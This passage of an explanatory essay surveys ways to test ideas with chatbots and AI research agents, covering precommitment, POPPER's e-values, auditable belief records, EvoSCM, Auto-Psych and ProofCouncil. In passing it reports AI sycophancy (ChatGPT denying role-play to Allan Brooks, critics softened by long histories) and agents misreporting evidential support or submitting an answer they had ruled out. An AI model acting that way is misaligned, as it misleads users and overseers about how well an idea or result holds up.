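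Some of the differences may also be noise. Klem and Peters gave each app every conflict three times, and 91% of the results were the same all three times. The manager can resubmit a few unaltered plans to see how often the verdict changes by itself. She should also recheck the two sound plans that failed, since the chatbot may have found a real flaw she missed.

The individual rows may help her more than the ratio does. The chatbot approved the plan that left urgent calls uncovered, so she shouldn't rely on its approval of her own arrangements for urgent calls. The ratio applies only to plans and flaws like these, and would be a poor guide to how well the same chatbot judges a marketing strategy.

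### Asking whether the criticism was sincere

Asking the chatbot directly whether it meant its criticism is less work than running twenty conversations, but a yes is weak evidence. A chatbot that had written empty criticism would probably also say yes, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. ChatGPT denied being stuck in a role-play when Allan Brooks asked. Even if the chatbot did mean its criticism, that would not make the criticism a real test of the user's idea.

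*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small example in which an AI checked its own critique of a research paper and found nothing wrong. A human reviewer who consulted the research paper was concerned that the critique could be biased or insufficiently validated.

Models' reports about their own answers are sometimes useful. Zhang and Li had every agent record whether the data supported its answer. After the evidence was reversed, agents that followed the reversed evidence claimed full support in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that kept the old answer. The question was specific, and anyone with the data could check the reply.

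The manager can similarly ask the chatbot to name the sentence in her plan that its main objection depends on, and to predict what its verdict would be if that sentence were different. Then she can change the sentence, submit the plan in a new conversation and see whether the prediction was right.

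## Which procedures produce real tests?

A prediction can turn out to be wrong only if someone makes it before seeing the result, so before editing her plan, the manager should ask the chatbot how its verdict would change. Users can apply the same standard to their own ideas through precommitment, which means stating before a test which result would count against the idea. The second exchange about the four-day week ended with such a commitment.

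### Naming the losing result in advance

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, examined how well models write such commitments. They collected 200 groups of four machine-learning papers, each of which left a question open, and had four models propose one small experiment per group. Every proposal had to fill in six fields. The table applies these fields to the manager's idea, with invented entries.

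| Field | Entry for the four-day week |
|---|---|
| Gap in the literature | Two published trials disagree about whether a shorter week reduces errors |
| Hypothesis | Rested developers make fewer errors |
| Minimal test | One team works four days for three months while a similar team works five |
| Decisive metric | Faults that customers report per hundred changes |
| Supporting result | The four-day team's rate is at least 20% lower |
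| Falsifying result | The four-day team's rate is no lower |

Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the proposals in pairs without being told which model had written each one. It made 1,200 comparisons, judging each pair in both orders. In 250 of them, it did not pick the same winner both times.

The researchers also tested the judge by damaging one field of a proposal at a time in 20 cases. The judge chose the intact proposal every time when the damage to the falsifying result was obvious, but in only about 54% of comparisons when the damage was subtler. As a control, the researchers reworded the field without making it worse, and the judge rated the two versions as tied every time. The judge was therefore responding to content, but it often failed to detect that a falsifying result had become less useful.

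Requiring proposals to name a falsifying result made them easier to check but not better. When two proposals were identical except that one left out the falsifying result, the judge did not consistently prefer the complete one. This comparison can't show whether having to name a falsifying result leads a model to think of a better experiment.

Writing an acceptable falsifying result seems to be easy for models. In an audit that scored five qualities separately, the judge found a difference in falsifiability in only 33 of 180 judgements. The proposals differed more in whether the experiment was small enough to run and whether the metric could settle the question. In one pair with nearly identical hypotheses, one proposal relied on an overall score that could have improved for many reasons, and the other measured the mechanism in question. The judge and most of the human annotators preferred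 the second.

Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, so the study measured how testable the ideas looked, not whether they were right.

### When the commitment is a ritual

A test is weak if the falsifying result is unlikely even when the idea is false. Suppose the manager promises to give up the four-day week if her team finishes no work at all in three months. If a flawed plan has a 1% chance of ending that way and a sound plan has none, the likelihood ratio of survival is 1/0.99, so survival would raise her confidence from 50% to only 50.3%. Her commitment is clear and she could keep it honestly, but it would almost never lead her to give up a flawed plan.

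The commitment is also useless if nobody looks for the result or acts on it. The manager might promise to stop if customers report more faults, then never count the reports. Or she might see the result and explain it away, like the agent that ruled out isopropyl ester and submitted it anyway. A commitment is more useful if it also records who will collect the figures, when, and what the manager will do if the figures are bad.

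### Multiplying the evidence

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, February 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that both proposes tests of a hypothesis and runs them. One agent derives a measurable implication of the hypothesis, and a second writes and runs code to test that implication on existing data. The system then combines the results of several such tests.

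Each test starts from the null hypothesis that the supposed effect doesn't exist. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Despite its name, POPPER therefore tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the user's idea. If it fails, the idea is unconfirmed but not refuted.

P-values are awkward to combine when people decide as they go whether to run another test. POPPER converts them into e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, gamblers can't expect to make money on such bets, so a large payout is evidence that it is false. POPPER uses the formula

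e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix in advance. With κ at 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p.

The system multiplies the e-values together and approves the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of wrongful approval. For a rate of 10%, the product must reach 10. This threshold limits wrongful approvals because the final product also averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If more than a tenth of runs ended at 10 or above, those runs alone would push the average over 1.

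Suppose the manager wants to test whether a four-day week reduces errors. Her company runs three trials, one after another, and randomly chooses which teams get Fridays off in each. The p-values in this example are invented.

| Implication | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers report fewer faults per hundred changes | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reviewers send back fewer changes per hundred | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
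| The team withdraws fewer changes per hundred after release | 0.01 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

The product passes 10 after the third trial, so she can accept the claim. If the third p-value had been 1, the e-value would have been 0.5 and the product would have fallen to 1.25. She may check the product after every trial and stop whenever she likes, but she has to include the disappointing trials. This requirement keeps her from making the same mistake as a user who resubmits an idea until a chatbot approves it and reports only the approval.

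One of POPPER's real runs tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signalling molecule in the immune system. The first test found nothing, and the product fell to 0.5. A second test, with a p-value of 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, well past the threshold.

### What the guarantee assumes

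The 10% limit holds only if the null hypothesis of each smaller test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Suppose the manager surveys staff on whether they would like a four-day week, and they say yes, with a p-value of 0.0001. The e-value is 50, which would be enough for approval on its own. But staff may want Fridays off even if a four-day week would not reduce their errors, so the survey does not test the claim.

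The three trials in the table have the same weakness if the manager uses them to support the bolder claim that a four-day week raises output. They can show that a four-day week reduces errors, but a team could make fewer errors and still finish less work. The guarantee would not have applied if she had entered the bolder claim as her hypothesis.

To filter out irrelevant tests, POPPER has a language model rate how closely each one follows from the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with and without this filter on 20 hypotheses about interleukin-2 with good experimental support and 50 false ones, which they made by shuffling the data. With the filter, POPPER approved 58% of the true hypotheses and 8% of the false ones, so approval should raise someone's confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 88%. Without the filter, it approved 90% of the true hypotheses and 34% of the false ones,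 so approval should raise confidence from 50% to only 73%.

The guarantee also requires the agent to choose each test before seeing the data for it, so POPPER shows the agent only column names and descriptions at first. The decision to stop must depend only on data the system has already used. When the researchers replaced the e-values with an older way of combining p-values, the rate of wrongful approvals on the three sets of hypotheses rose from 8–10% to 17–31%.

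No formula can make up for a model that does the tests badly. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER wrongly approved 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The researchers attributed 36% of POPPER's failures to misinterpreted p-values, 28% to ineffective tests and 17% to tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis. The models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But shuffled data are an easy case, because shuffling removes the misleading correlations that real data contain.

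### Tying each change of mind to evidence

POPPER calculates how much each result counts. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) leaves that judgement to the agent but requires it to keep a record. Under the paper's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can label a hypothesis "supported" only at 80% or above and "refuted" only at 20% or below. The software never deletes an entry, so anyone can look up the evidence behind each change.

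The researchers tried the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favours. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 50%, and the evidence lowered it to 14%. The agent then proposed a refined version at 58%, and the evidence lowered that to 18%. Someone trying to save the idea could have made the same refinement, but here the record includes both the refinement and its failure.

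An agent without the protocol spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the protocol had a tool for updating beliefs, and each use that changed a belief counted as an update. The comparison therefore shows that this agent followed the procedure, but not that its conclusions were better.

Every hypothesis in the record that started above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or may not have severely tested the ones it favoured. If ten independent hypotheses each had an 80% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 11% of the time, so a long unbroken run of successes should make a reader suspicious. The agent also certified its own evidence, so the protocol can prove that it cited a result before changing its assessment, but not that the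 result justified the change.

### Making rival explanations disagree

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write its beliefs as structural causal models instead of ordinary sentences. Each model lists what affects what and gives an equation for each effect. The agent keeps several rival models and looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most. It records every model's prediction, runs the experiment and revises the models that were wrong. It keeps a revised model only if that model also fits the results of all earlier experiments.

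In one simulated world, the agent had to discover how a force between objects weakens with distance. Its early model predicted too strong a force at medium distances, so the agent added a term that weakened the force there. This left errors at very short distances, which a later revision corrected. A change made only to fit the last result might have passed the check against earlier data, but the revised model then had to predict the next experiment.

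With GPT-5.5, the method succeeded in 56% of single attempts on the simulated physics problems, compared with 7% for the same model in the standard agent. The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time and measured how well the agent explained the hidden laws.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75% |
| Free rewriting instead of structured revisions | 71% |
| One model instead of six rivals | 63% |
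| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47% |

The choice of experiment mattered as much as the form of the hypotheses. The manager can use this part of the method without equations. If companies with a four-day week have a low error rate, she can't tell whether rest helped or the companies were already well run, so she should check whether errors fell after the change.

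All of these experiments were simulations. In a real company, trials are expensive, the results are noisy and nobody can look up the true law afterwards.

### Objections in the form of numbers

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to experiments with people. Its system, Auto-Psych, writes theories of human judgement as computer programs, tests them on paid online participants and revises the theories. In one task, people see two sequences of coin flips and choose which looks more random.

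A critic agent proposes eight statistics on which the best current theory might fail. For each one, the system simulates data from the theory and compares them with what people did. The system passes only significant differences to the agent that writes the next theories, so an objection that merely sounds good doesn't get through.

The researchers later found a clear example of such a failure in their own analysis. People seldom chose a sequence of all heads or all tails as the more random one, whatever they compared it with. The best existing theory predicted that they would be nearly indifferent if the other sequence also rarely switched between heads and tails.

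This critic can raise false alarms too. Each statistic has a 5% chance of differing significantly even if the theory is correct, so with eight independent statistics, a correct theory would fail at least one about 34% of the time. The critic's objections are therefore more useful for suggesting new theories than for rejecting the old one.

The strongest evidence for the results comes from a follow-up experiment with 1,108 people, for which the researchers had registered their predictions in advance. Participants had to work out which object a speaker meant by a single word. Two of three theories that Auto-Psych had discovered predicted their choices significantly better than the best theory it had started with. The best new theory had 17 adjustable parameters, while the starting theories had at most seven, and extra parameters make it easier to fit almost any data. But the researchers had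 set its parameters using earlier data, so they couldn't be adjusted to fit the new results.

Auto-Psych also chooses experiments for which its theories make different predictions. Prystawski and colleagues mention recent simulations in which random experiments sometimes worked better, as random examples did in Batista and Griffiths's number game. Choosing between rival theories works only if one of them is close to the truth, but a random experiment can expose a mistake they all share.

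### A critic that hasn't read the history

Mathematical proofs can be tested without experiments, by checking them for errors. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The critic normally remembers earlier drafts. If it accepts a draft, the system asks a new critic with no memory of the conversation, and accepts the proof only if the new critic does too.

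The researchers entered the system in FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions were not public. Expert referees judged six of its answers correct or needing only minor revision. On another problem, the critic with a memory accepted seven successive drafts, but new critics rejected every one. The referees later found the answer incomplete.

Both critics were the same model, so the history probably made the difference. It may have weakened the first critic's objections, much as Allan Brooks's long conversation led other chatbots to go along with it. But this was one problem, and the seven drafts probably had much the same gap, so they aren't seven independent tests.

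Using a new critic didn't protect against errors that the model itself couldn't recognise. On one problem, the system accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references didn't support. The researchers later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, and it identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing a human solution, and confidently agreed with the referees' reports after reading them. A user with neither the solution nor the reports would have seen only the recommendation for minor revisions.

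The opposite error occurred on a different problem, where the critic rejected every draft of a proof that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions.

The system could also answer the wrong question. In a separate trial, Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from mathematicians, who reviewed 21 of the answers. Five were complete solutions, but two others solved an easier version of the problem. A critic that reads the question the same way as the answer's author will accept such an answer, because the proof contains no error.

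### Advice for people who think they have made a discovery

Most people with a new theory have neither referees nor a team of agents. The writer eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers them three steps:

1. Open a conversation with a leading model that knows nothing about the project, ideally from a new account, and decide beforehand how much its answer will count. Attach a written account of the project and ask for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is.
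2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis and look for a prediction that other theories don't make. Design an experiment that would show if the hypothesis is false, register the prediction and the planned analysis, and run it.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evaluation, the data and the registered plan, and politely ask other people for feedback.

The suggested prompt for the first step asks whether the project is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether its author is doing real research or has been fooled. It also tells the model to keep several hypotheses about the project in mind and give each a probability.

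The post warns users not to take a critical answer back to the chatbot that helped them, because that chatbot will probably persuade them to dismiss it. When Brooks did this, ChatGPT eventually agreed with the criticism, but another user's chatbot might not. The new model can also become less critical as a conversation goes on and the user's messages show what they hope to hear.

The second step drew the strongest objection in the comments. One reader argued that much good science lacks either a hypothesis or an experiment, since scientists also do observational studies, build instruments and explain existing results. Even a new theory that makes the same predictions as the old one can be valuable if it makes them more simply. The reader worried that people would think the post set unrealistic standards just to win an argument. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether they know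 the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but was afraid to add the exceptions, because people who have been fooled would assume the exceptions apply to them. The post does include an exception for pure mathematics.

Some scientific theories make no new predictions, but most of them can still be tested. If a theory should make the same predictions as an old one, someone can calculate a few and see whether they match. If it explains existing results, someone can check whether it would have explained the opposite results equally well. A user may not need an experiment to test her idea, but the test must be one that the idea could fail.

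Another reader suggested asking the model about related work and about what counts as good evidence in the field. This may be more useful than asking whether the idea is valid, since the user can look up the papers the model names.

### Who or what gives the verdict

The procedures differ most in what finally decides whether the idea has passed.

| What decides | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
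| A proof checker | The computer-checked parts of a ProofCouncil proof | The theorem may not be the one the user meant |
| Data | POPPER, EvoSCM, Auto-Psych, the experiment in the LessWrong advice | The test may not follow from the idea, or a simulation may differ from the world |
| An independent expert | The FirstProof referees | Experts can be wrong, and few have time |
| More text from a model | Lit2Test's judge, ProofCouncil's critics, the first step of the LessWrong advice | The critic may share the author's mistakes |

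The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol belongs partly in the second row and partly in the last, because its evidence came from calculations but the agent interpreted the results.

A proof checker provides the strictest of these tests. ProofCouncil made progress on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and an agent translated the main parts of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. This settles whether those steps are correct, but people still had to confirm that the Lean version stated the right theorem. A sharper form of the result has not been checked in Lean.

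Text from another model is the weakest kind of verdict, but it has some value. The new critics in ProofCouncil were right about the seven drafts, and the first step of the LessWrong advice takes a few minutes and may prevent months of wasted work. A model's verdict works best as a quick first filter. Users can calibrate it by submitting ideas of known quality, as in the manager's experiment with 20 plans.

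Some ideas can't be settled by data, proof or an expert. Suppose the manager believes that a company should give everyone the same day off because equal treatment is fair. She can still commit to her judgments in advance by writing down, before she asks a chatbot for criticism, what she thinks would be fair in ten difficult cases, such as an employee who needs a different day to care for a sick parent. She then gives the principle and the cases, without her answers, to a model in a new conversation and asks what the principle implies for each case.

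If the principle implies an answer she rejects, she has to change the principle or her judgement of the case, and a written record will show which she changed. She can also check whether the principle, as she worded it, implies any answer at all. This procedure tests whether her views are consistent, but consistent views can still be badly mistaken. If all ten answers match her judgements, she has learned that she can apply the principle to those cases without contradicting herself, but someone who disagrees with her about fairness has no new reason to accept it.
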